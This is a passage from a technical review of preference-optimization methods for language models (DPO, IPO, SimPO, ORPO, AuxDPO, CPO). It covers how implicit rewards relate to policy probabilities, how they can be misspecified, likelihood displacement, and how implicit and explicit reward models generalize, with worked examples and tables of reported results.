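On a harder task, following general instructions with an 8-billion-parameter model, the methods' results differed by whether the loss uses the gap between the two responses' scores, not by choice rule. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO use this gap. The other four losses are *pointwise*, meaning they raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's without reference to the gap. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with an AI judge, the first four methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this split gave the largest difference between groups. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed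 the same pattern.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. The responses to a prompt can all score high or all score low, and a pointwise loss keeps penalizing that shared level even when the ranking is already correct. A loss on the gap between two responses' scores doesn't depend on the shared level. They expect the waste to matter only when the task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model, which would explain why the smaller model's results overlapped.

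Their tests also show how much the training schedule can matter. In its original one-stage form, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, another AI-judged benchmark. When they moved supervised fine-tuning into a separate first stage, it won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. A researcher comparing DPO with the original ORPO could therefore have credited DPO's loss with a large advantage that came from its training schedule.

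ORPO's results elsewhere are consistent with this. In Liu and colleagues' tests on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, ORPO averaged 31.6 against DPO's 26.8 when training started from the base Mistral 7B, but 32.6 against 34.2 when it started from the instruction-tuned version. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports equal averages for the two methods on SmolLM-3B, but 2.12 for ORPO and 6.45 for DPO on Llama-3.2-3B. KTO and SimPO stayed within 0.2 points of DPO on all three language models in that comparison. Because ORPO matched DPO on one language model and scored far lower on another, the low score looks more like a training failure than a result of the methods' different models of human choice.

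In the study with the most variants, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with DPO and five times with each of 19 alternatives, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DPO averaged 49.8%, and no alternative was significantly better after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher, but that gap wasn't significant with only five runs per method and such a strict threshold. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, SimPO scored 85.8%, ahead of DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%) and KTO (80.2%).

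SimPO's settings may explain part of its poor performance at the smaller model size. Li lists a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. Because SimPO averages over tokens, the chosen response's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's, on average, for the gap to reach the margin. Formatting also matters, because GSM8K requires answers in a fixed form, and Li found that SimPO's 7-billion-parameter model was unusually good at producing it. Five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K differed by only 0.54 points on a harder maths benchmark.

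These comparisons make it hard to argue that developers should choose a loss for its theory of human choice. They don't show that people's choices follow Bradley–Terry, or that the rule is irrelevant to what a policy learns. Li's pairs came from a model's own attempts at maths problems, and an AI system labeled the general instructions that Gorbatovski and colleagues used. Of their tasks, only the Reddit summaries had human labels. The rules are also hard to tell apart on these data. With one label per pair, there are no percentages to fit, and every rule pushes toward the chosen response. The rules differ mainly in how hard they push and when they stop, and a developer can adjust both with beta, the learning rate and the length of training.

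The choice rule makes a larger difference to anyone who reads the scores. Suppose 90% of labelers prefer one of two responses. A DPO policy that fits their preferences perfectly has an implicit reward gap of 2.2, while an IPO policy that does so has a gap of 0.4. Someone who read 0.4 as log-odds would conclude that only 60% of labelers preferred that response. The policy's weights and the reference model don't record which loss was used in training, so anyone interpreting the scores needs that information from the developer.

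## What preferences the trained weights can hold and reveal

DPO trains the labelers' preferences into the policy's weights, and anyone who also has the reference model can compute them as implicit rewards. But a network may be unable to express the preferences behind the labels, even with unlimited data. Even a correct implicit reward can rank responses in a different order than the policy's probabilities do.

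### Rewards that a network cannot express

Rafailov and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers every reward because the policy can be any distribution. A real network has a fixed number of weights, and each setting of the weights gives one implicit reward function. Gopalan and colleagues picture the reward functions of a network with $d$ weights as a surface of at most $d$ dimensions, in a space with one dimension for every possible response to every prompt. If the true reward is on the surface, DPO finds it given enough data. Otherwise DPO projects the true reward onto the surface, weighting each pair of responses by how often labelers compared it. Pukdee and colleagues found the same projection for labelers who break the Bradley–Terry rule. Here the labelers follow the rule perfectly, so triangle-curl is zero and the misspecification comes entirely from the network.

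A small example from the paper shows how badly this can turn out. A prompt has three possible responses, D, E and F, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(D) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(E) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(F) = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1.$$

The reference model has $\theta = 0$ and gives each response a probability of 1/3. Raising $\theta$ makes D more likely and E less likely, but F always stays between them, so no value of $\theta$ produces the correct order of E, then D, then F. A negative $\theta$ puts E first but ranks F above D.

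With beta at 1, the implicit reward of D is $\theta$ higher than that of F and $2\theta$ higher than that of E. Each pair then calls for a different value of $\theta$:

| Pair | How often labelers choose the first | $\theta$ that fits this pair exactly |
|---|---|---|
| D over F | 73% | 1 |
| E over D | 73% | −0.5 |
| E over F | 88% | −2 |

DPO has to compromise, and the compromise depends on how often the developers showed labelers each pair, even if the labelers' preferences stay the same. Suppose the data contain 50 comparisons of D with F and only 5 of each other pair. The loss is then lowest at $\theta = 0.40$, where the policy gives D 47%, F 32% and E 21%. E, the response that labelers like best, has become the least likely, and the policy's average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.90. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the loss is lowest at $\theta = -0.43$, E gets 48%, and the average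 reward rises to 2.17.

The calculation uses the exact choice probabilities and finds the exact minimum of the loss, so neither sampling noise nor incomplete optimization explains this result. The reference model gives all three responses the same probability, so none of them is rare. IPO also puts E last with the unbalanced data, where its $\theta$ is 0.10.

RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward in this way, because the policy can always stay at the reference model, where the KL penalty is zero. With $\beta = 1$, the RLHF objective for this one-weight policy is highest at $\theta \approx -1.0$, where E gets 67%.

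### AuxDPO

RLHF does better in the example because it learns the reward in a separate network, which can represent all three scores. When it then trains the policy, any part of the reward that the policy can't act on has no effect. Suppose the rewards for D and E rise by the same amount. A small increase in $\theta$ from zero moves probability from E to D, so the extra reward gained on D cancels the extra reward lost on E, leaving no added reason to change $\theta$. DPO has no separate network to represent that part of the reward, so that part distorts the fit.

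Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of every response in the training data:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big).$$

If the offsets could take any values, they could fit all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to values that, if they were rewards, would give the policy no push in any direction away from the reference model. In the example, this means that D and E must have the same offset, while F's can be anything. One choice of $\theta$ and offsets then fits all the preferences exactly:

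| Response | Implicit reward at $\theta = -0.5$, up to a constant | Offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| E | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals have the same gaps as the true rewards, so all three choice probabilities are right, and it no longer matters how often labelers compared each pair. In the paper's simulation with the unbalanced data, AuxDPO reached a $\theta$ of −0.50, which gives E a probability of 51% and an average reward of 2.20. That $\theta$ is only about halfway to the RLHF optimum of −1.0, because the theory behind the restriction is an approximation that becomes accurate when beta is large.

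AuxDPO gives a better policy here, but the preference for D over F was in the offsets, which are not part of the finished policy. The implicit reward computed from this policy and its reference model is therefore half a point higher for F than for D, although labelers choose D over F 73% of the time.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten possible answers each. The model got 25.4% right before this training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, with the correct answer as the chosen response, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They report that AuxDPO was also clearly better when training could change only the last block of the network or a small add-on to it. That fits their explanation,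 since a policy with fewer trainable weights can express fewer rewards.

Misspecification is a less certain explanation for the gains when all 8 billion weights are trainable. The experiments applied the restriction to one small batch at a time, with four pairs per processor. With so many weights and so few responses, the only offsets that satisfy the restriction exactly are almost certainly zeros, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. Gopalan and colleagues avoid this by replacing the strict restriction with a penalty and adding a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The offsets in these runs therefore don't do quite what the theory describes, and they might help for another reason, such as letting the policy ignore mislabeled pairs.

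The example is also extreme, with one weight for three responses. A large network has far more weights than its preference dataset has responses, so it may be able to fit every training pair. The surface argument still applies to responses outside that dataset, but nobody has measured how far a large model's best implicit reward is from the true reward.

### One policy, many implicit rewards

The policy in the three-response example from the DPO derivation gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Its implicit reward depends on which reference model the calculation uses:

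| Response | Policy | Implicit reward with the true reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Implicit reward with another reference (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.179 | −1.03 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.292 | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.529 | 0.97 | −0.28 |

With the true reference model, C ranks first and the predicted chance that a labeler picks C over A is 88%. With the other reference model, A ranks first and that chance is 30%. The policy is the same in both columns, so its weights alone don't determine an implicit reward.

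This is a practical problem when the starting point isn't public. Suppose a developer releases a pretrained model and a finished assistant, but not the fine-tuned model on which DPO started. An inspector might use the pretrained model as the reference. The resulting log ratio is a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{final}}}{\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}}.$$

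Only the first term on the right comes from the preference labels. A response could score highly just because supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to write in complete sentences. Not knowing beta matters less, because a wrong value rescales all the scores without changing their order.

Any two language models $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that give positive probability to the same responses define an implicit reward $r = \beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $\pi$ is always the optimal policy for that reward. Substituting $r$ into the formula for the optimal policy confirms this, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ turns $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ into $\pi$ and $Z(x)$ equals 1. For example, a model fine-tuned on sonnets is the optimal policy for a reward that favors sonnets, even if the fine-tuning used no preference comparisons.

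Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, make a stronger claim, which is that supervised fine-tuning learns an implicit reward in the same way that DPO does. They begin with imitation learning, in which a policy should behave like an expert without moving too far from a reference model. This problem has an equivalent form with a reward in it. For any given reward, an inner step finds the policy with the best average reward after the KL penalty, which is exactly RLHF's objective. An outer step then looks for a reward that makes the expert's responses score well compared with what that policy achieves. Because the inner step has a known solution, Wang and colleagues can write the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does. If they measure the difference from the expert by total variation distance, the quantity to maximize becomes

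$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{expert}}\big[\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \text{terms that they treat as constants}.$$

This is the ordinary objective of supervised fine-tuning, which makes the expert's responses as probable as possible. The derivation is looser than DPO's, since one step holds only for rewards between −1/2 and 1/2 and the final objective doesn't keep them in that range. The reference model's probabilities affect how strongly each pair changes the weights in DPO, but in supervised fine-tuning they are a constant that drops out of the gradient. Supervised fine-tuning would therefore be the same with any other reference model.

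Expert answers contain information about what people want, which is why InstructGPT's developers used them. But the same mathematics would also give an implicit reward to a model fine-tuned on spam, so the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence that a policy has learned human preferences. To show that it has, the scores have to predict choices that the policy didn't train on.

### Scoring a response higher without writing it more often

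At a beta of 4, the optimal policy in the three-response example ranked the responses correctly by implicit reward but still wrote the worst one most often. The same can happen at a lower beta if the reference model strongly favors the rejected response. Suppose beta is 0.5 and the chosen response has a true reward 1 point higher than the rejected one, so that labelers pick it 73% of the time. Suppose also that the reference model's log-ratio between the two is −3, which means it is about 20 times as likely to write the rejected response. For the optimal policy, the log-ratio is

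$$-3 + \frac{1}{0.5} = -1.$$

The policy is still $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. Its implicit reward gap is $0.5 \times (-1 + 3) = 1$, which is exactly right, so training has fully met its objective. Someone who looked only at the implicit reward would wrongly conclude that the policy favors the response people prefer.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often real models give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, a rate called *ranking accuracy*. Reward accuracy instead compares the implicit rewards of the two responses, so the pair above would count as correct. The study tested four open models, including Zephyr and Tülu 2, both trained with DPO. On one dataset, ranking accuracy was between 40% and 42%, below the 50% expected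 from random guessing.

Length explains part of this, because longer responses are usually less probable and labelers often prefer them. Averaging the log-probability over tokens, as SimPO does, raised the four models' accuracy to 53% or 54%. But standard methods of generating text don't follow these adjusted probabilities, so Chen and colleagues report accuracy both with and without the averaging.

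Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy the models would have had if training had reached the exact optimum, using the log-odds of the raters' choices as the reward gap. They computed this ideal accuracy for a range of betas and took the median for each model. The models fell short of it by 19 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the calculation adjusted for length. The ideal figures are inexact because the log-odds are infinite when all the raters agree, so in those cases they replaced 100% with a number slightly below it. Still, the size of the shortfall suggests that most of the wrong rankings came from training that stopped far from the optimum.

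Their training runs, which used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, support this. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the gap widened on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. When the held-out loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

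A short theorem explains why a falling loss is compatible with so few corrections. If the reference model favors the rejected response by a log-ratio of $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on that pair is at most

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

For the pair above, $c$ is 3 and beta is 0.5, so the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.20. At the optimum, the loss is still 0.31 whenever the label favors the better response, which is too high. For long responses, $c$ can be 30. With beta at 0.1, the loss would then have to fall to about 0.05.

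Ranking accuracy is not necessarily a good training target. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the Pythia model's responses with those of a baseline. The win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training, but as the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A policy almost never writes either of two particular 300-token responses word for word, so their relative probability is only weak evidence about the responses users will see.

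### Likelihood displacement

As in the Pythia-410M runs, the chosen response can lose probability during DPO training, often along with the rejected one. Gopalan and colleagues, who summarize earlier work by Razin and others, call this *likelihood displacement*. Suppose beta is 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 20 and the rejected one's falls by 60. The implicit rewards are −2 and −6, so the policy predicts the labeler's choice with 98% confidence. Yet the chosen response is about 500 million times less likely than before training. This pair counts as a success in both reward accuracy and contextual preference accuracy. Wills and colleagues, who connect the second measure to the DPO loss, therefore warn that a high value doesn't establish that the policy's responses have improved.

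The dataset doesn't show which responses gained the lost probability, but an inspector can find out by sampling from the policy. The implicit reward is no help in judging those samples. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big],$$

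which is never negative. A policy that has moved all its probability to gibberish gives that gibberish a positive average score.

Displacement isn't always harmful, since a chosen response should lose probability when the model could write a better one. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points out that pairwise labels alone don't determine whether such a drop is good or bad. It proposes adding ratings of how much better the chosen response is, and proves that accurate ratings let a policy learn from fewer comparisons than DPO needs. But these ratings don't compare the two responses with others the model could write, and whether their probabilities should rise or fall depends on that comparison.

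Gopalan and colleagues' one-weight example is worse than ordinary displacement. The best response loses probability while a response that labelers like less gains it. This happens at the exact minimum of the loss, so better optimization wouldn't prevent it.

One way to limit how much probability shifts to bad responses is to train several policies and combine them. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the preference data into separate parts and train one policy on each with a modified DPO loss. The combined policy gives each response roughly the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A response that became likely in only one policy, perhaps by accident, therefore stays unlikely. They report better results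 than DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

### Whether DPO and RLHF have the same goal

Yang and colleagues treat the disagreement between implicit reward and probability as evidence of a deeper problem. They claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if RLHF's optimal policy favors every chosen response over the rejected one, which requires

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

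for every pair in the data. When this condition fails, they argue, RLHF stops at a finite log-ratio that may still favor the rejected response, while DPO pushes the chosen response's relative probability up without limit.

The pair with a reference log-ratio of −3 is a direct test, because −3 is less than −2 and the condition fails. RLHF's optimal log-ratio is −1. If DPO has unlimited labels and 73% of them favor the better response, its average loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is 1, which also means a log-ratio of −1, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails. Chen and colleagues prove this in general for a policy that can be any distribution, assuming only that choices follow Bradley–Terry and that the data contain the true choice percentages. Barla and colleagues show that, with finite data, the policy RLHF finds for its fitted reward is always one of the policies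 that minimize the DPO loss. Neither result depends on which response the reference model favors.

Yang and colleagues make an error in the part of their proof meant to show that the methods differ. They start with RLHF's optimal policy, make the chosen response slightly more probable, and observe that the DPO loss on the pair falls. But this holds only if the same response wins every comparison. If it wins 73% of them, the change lowers the loss on those and raises it by more on the other 27%. In that case, widening the implicit reward gap from 1 to 2 raises the average loss from 0.58 to 0.66.

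If the same response always wins, the DPO loss falls no matter how well the reference model ranks the pair. The argument would then show that DPO and RLHF differ even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. With such labels, an explicit reward model would also learn an ever larger gap unless restrained, so RLHF would move in the same direction as DPO. The paper concedes in an appendix that DPO's substitution is valid whichever response the optimal policy favors, and later in that appendix gives a formula in which DPO has the same optimal log-ratio as RLHF.

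The practical concern behind the theorem is reasonable. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in one dataset failed their condition, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference model and beta at 0.1. The standard deviation of the reference log-ratios was about 47, while the reward gap divided by beta averaged only 0.20. That average implies a reward gap of 0.02, or a 50.5% preference, so the reward scores were probably not in log-odds and the true gap is probably larger. But even a reward gap of 3 would shift the log-ratio by only 30, so many pairs would probably still fail.

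Their alternative, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin from the implicit reward gap inside the loss, so the policy has to favor the chosen response more strongly. The margin is larger when the reference model finds the two responses improbable. To test it, Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses, then trained on the rest of the data. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, the results were:

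| Share of the data used to damage the reference model | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

With the undamaged model, and an older judge, the difference was much smaller, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for CPO.

These results are good evidence that DPO depends on its reference model and that a margin can help when that model is poor. The experiments didn't include RLHF, so they don't show that it would have done better than DPO. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, in which the loss treats the reference model as neutral whenever it favors the rejected response. This fix removes the cases that, according to their theory, cause the problem, but it scored only 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. Much of CPO's benefit therefore seems to come from something other than removing those cases.

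DPO and RLHF can produce different policies when the policy can't represent every distribution, even if Yang and colleagues' condition holds. In the example with one weight, the reference model gives D, E and F equal probabilities, so every log-ratio is zero and the condition holds for every pair. With the unbalanced data, DPO makes the best response the least likely of the three, while RLHF with an accurate reward model makes it the most likely.

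## How well the implicit reward judges new responses

Researchers usually test whether an implicit reward predicts choices outside its training data by measuring its reward accuracy on unseen pairs, where guessing gets 50%. The natural comparison is an explicit reward model trained from the same language model on the same training pairs.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In theory, the two scorers should agree, given unlimited data and flexible enough networks. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) checked whether this holds for real networks in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They used three open models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and three preference datasets: Anthropic's dialogues, UltraFeedback, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For each of the nine combinations, they trained one policy with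 DPO and one explicit reward model. They tested both on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

On the familiar datasets, the implicit reward averaged 76.7% accuracy and the explicit model 76.6%. On the unfamiliar ones, the averages were 63.5% and 66.3%. The explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data, by up to 7 points. Even when the implicit reward did better on familiar data, it could do worse on unfamiliar data. With Gemma 7B and Anthropic's dialogues, it was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit model on held-out pairs but 2 points less accurate on unfamiliar data.

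Switching datasets changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time. In one test, they trained both reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but a different language model wrote the responses. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit model in both tests.

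The exceptions came mostly after training on the Arena votes. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, Gemma 2B's implicit reward averaged 60.1% after Arena training, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model did better, averaging 69.4% compared with 63.8% for the implicit reward.

Lin and colleagues didn't establish what caused the gap. They mention a conjecture from earlier work that DPO's task is harder because a policy must learn to write good responses, while a reward model only has to recognize them.

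### What each scorer learns from one pair

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer a different explanation, which starts with how a network computes the two scores. After reading a piece of text, a language model has turned it into a long list of numbers, its *hidden representation* of the text so far. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation of the prompt and the whole response, $h_{x,y}$, by a list of trained weights $u$ and adds up the results:

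$$r_\phi(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}.$$

A language model instead multiplies the representation by a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary to get the probabilities of the next token. The implicit reward is calculated from these probabilities, so it depends on the rows for the particular tokens in the response.

To find out what difference this makes, Razin and colleagues hold the hidden representations fixed, so that training can change only $u$ or the table. They then work out how one training step on a pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$ changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. For the explicit model, the change is

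$$\Delta r_\phi(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\;\, h_{\bar x,\bar y}\cdot\big(h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the scorer currently gives to the wrong choice. The new response gains if its representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Its wording matters only through the representation. Since representations partly encode meaning, a label that favors "yes" can also raise the score of "certainly".

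For the implicit reward, the change compares every token of the new response with every token of the two training responses. Up to terms that are negligible at small learning rates, it is

$$\Delta \hat r_\theta(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[\sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y_w)\; h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}\cdot h_{x,y_{w,<l}} \;-\; \sum_{k,l} \rho_{kl}(y_l)\; h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}\cdot h_{x,y_{l,<l}}\Big].$$

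The dot products measure how similar the text before one token is to the text before the other. The coefficient $\rho$ depends on the tokens themselves. If $a$ is the new response's token and $b$ the training response's, and $p$ and $q$ are the next-token probabilities in their respective contexts, then

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v).$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. When they differ, $\rho$ can be negative, and similarity to the chosen response then lowers the new response's score.

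Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer, and the policy gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "certainly" 40% and "no" 10%. A labeler chooses "yes" over "no". Apart from a positive factor that all the words share, one training step changes their implicit rewards as follows:

| Response | Effect of the chosen "yes" | Effect of the rejected "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
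| "certainly" | −0.48 | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| "no" | −0.18 | −1.22 | −1.40 |
| "nope" (probability near zero) | −0.08 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

"Certainly" means the same as the preferred response, "yes", but its score falls because probabilities must sum to 1 and the probability of "yes" has just risen. The score of "nope", which means the opposite, falls by exactly the same amount.

### A theorem about unseen words

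Razin and colleagues turn this tie into a general result, their Theorem 2, which needs three assumptions:

- The hidden representations don't change during training.
- Every response in the training data is a single token.
- Some setting of the weights lets each scorer rank all the training pairs correctly.

Both scorers then learn from the training pairs by gradient descent with a small enough learning rate and eventually fit them perfectly. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as responses in training.

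Under these conditions the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on the test pairs, however long training lasts and however good the representations are. The labels change only the rows for the tokens they contain. The probabilities of unseen tokens still change, because probabilities must add up to 1, but the adjustment is the same for all of them after a given prompt. Their implicit rewards therefore tie, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

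The explicit model can do better. After enough training, it correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly, where $u^*$ is the set of weights that separates the chosen from the rejected training responses by the widest margin. If the network represents "certainly" much as it does "yes", and "nope" much as it does "no", the explicit model will rank the new pair correctly, but it could still fail if the representations are poorly organized.

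Real DPO training also changes the representations, so the implicit reward won't necessarily give equal scores to words it wasn't trained on. The theorem also doesn't rule out generalization to new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, an implicit reward can be accurate on new prompts when the responses appeared in training.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

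Razin and colleagues first tested the theory on full networks, with all the weights trainable, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", as the chosen ones, and four disagreeing responses, such as "My judgement: no", as the rejected ones. They trained an explicit reward model and an implicit one from each of four small language models. Both kinds always ranked the original responses correctly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were right 100% of the time, while the implicit rewards were right 2.2% of the time on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones.

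An accuracy of 2% is much worse than the theorem's 50%, probably in part because of how the paraphrases were worded. Two of the four rejected responses in training begin with "My", as do both agreeing paraphrases but neither disagreeing one. A scorer that had learned to give lower scores to responses starting with "My" would get nearly every paraphrased pair wrong. That would be a clear example of the dependence on tokens that Razin and colleagues describe, but the accuracy might have been closer to 50% with other paraphrases.

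Their larger experiment used six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. One set of scorers trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect maths solutions. For the first set, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The accuracies, averaged over models and test sets, were:

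| Training data | Test data | Explicit model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench's maths pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback (all versions) and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

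The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model on reworded responses, as the theory predicts, but in the UltraFeedback results the rewording didn't widen the gap. The explicit model lost 8.7 points and the implicit reward lost 4.4. On the paraphrases alone, they lost 6.5 and 6.7. Most of the implicit reward's disadvantage was already present on ordinary test pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute this to wording too, since an unseen test response is usually similar in meaning to something in the training data but uses other words. That is plausible, but it means that this part of the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. In the maths results, the implicit reward did drop further, from near perfect to near chance on pairs that the explicit model still judged almost perfectly.

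The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects comes from two test sets. After UltraFeedback training, the implicit reward scored 73.7% on RewardBench's maths pairs, against 51.3% for the explicit model, and 83.0% on its code pairs, against 75.4%. The two tied at about 59% on RewardMATH. After maths training, both scored below 50% on every version of UltraFeedback, so the implicit reward's only meaningful lead was on code (74.0% against 60.4%). Oddly, the implicit reward scored much higher on RewardBench's maths pairs after training on UltraFeedback's chat data (73.7%) than after training on maths (51.5%).

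Lin and colleagues found the opposite on much the same material. After they trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, its implicit reward scored 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning section (maths and code), while the explicit model scored 83.0%. They used a single model and many more training pairs, so it is unclear whether the implicit reward works better on a new subject in general or only did so with a small training set. Razin and colleagues leave open whether there are cases where it consistently does better, and why.

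The implicit rewards also separate responses less than the explicit models do. Measured in standard deviations of each scorer's own rewards, the average gap between two UltraFeedback test responses was 1.01 for the explicit models and 0.81 for the implicit rewards. This matters for reinforcement learning, because a policy learns slowly when its responses all get similar rewards.

### Judging a response without being able to write it

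Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture that the implicit reward judges responses less well because its policy also has to generate them. If so, the implicit reward should do worst on tasks where finding an answer is much harder than checking one. Razin and colleagues argue against the conjecture with a proof and an experiment.

The proof uses the fact that the implicit reward measures a change in probability. It shows that the implicit reward can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if the policy's total probability of answering correctly has grown by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly once in a billion attempts, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 1. The factor is then about 22,000, so the implicit reward could rank every correct response above every incorrect one while the policy solves the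 problem only about once in 45,000 attempts.

For the experiment they chose Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, since it only requires looking up each connection, but no known method finds such routes quickly in large networks. Each prompt described a network with 10 points. The chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected one listed the same points in an order that didn't work. Starting from the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, they trained both scorers on 1,000 such pairs:

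| | Explicit model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct routes generated | – | 0 |

The policy produced no valid route for any network, in training or test, although its implicit reward recognized valid routes slightly better than the explicit model did. The policy made one attempt per network, so its chance of success may not be exactly zero. A network with only one valid route has 20 correct answers (ten starting points and two directions) among 3.6 million possible orderings. Even a policy a hundred times more likely than chance to give a correct answer would succeed only about once in 1,800 attempts.

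The result shows that an implicit reward can judge responses well even if its policy can't generate them well. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating responses may still help explain why DPO sometimes produces worse policies than RLHF.

They also tested two smaller differences between the scorers. An explicit model uses only the representation at the end of the response, while the implicit reward uses those throughout the response. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained an explicit model on the average of all the response's representations and, separately, an implicit reward without a reference model. Neither change removed the gap.

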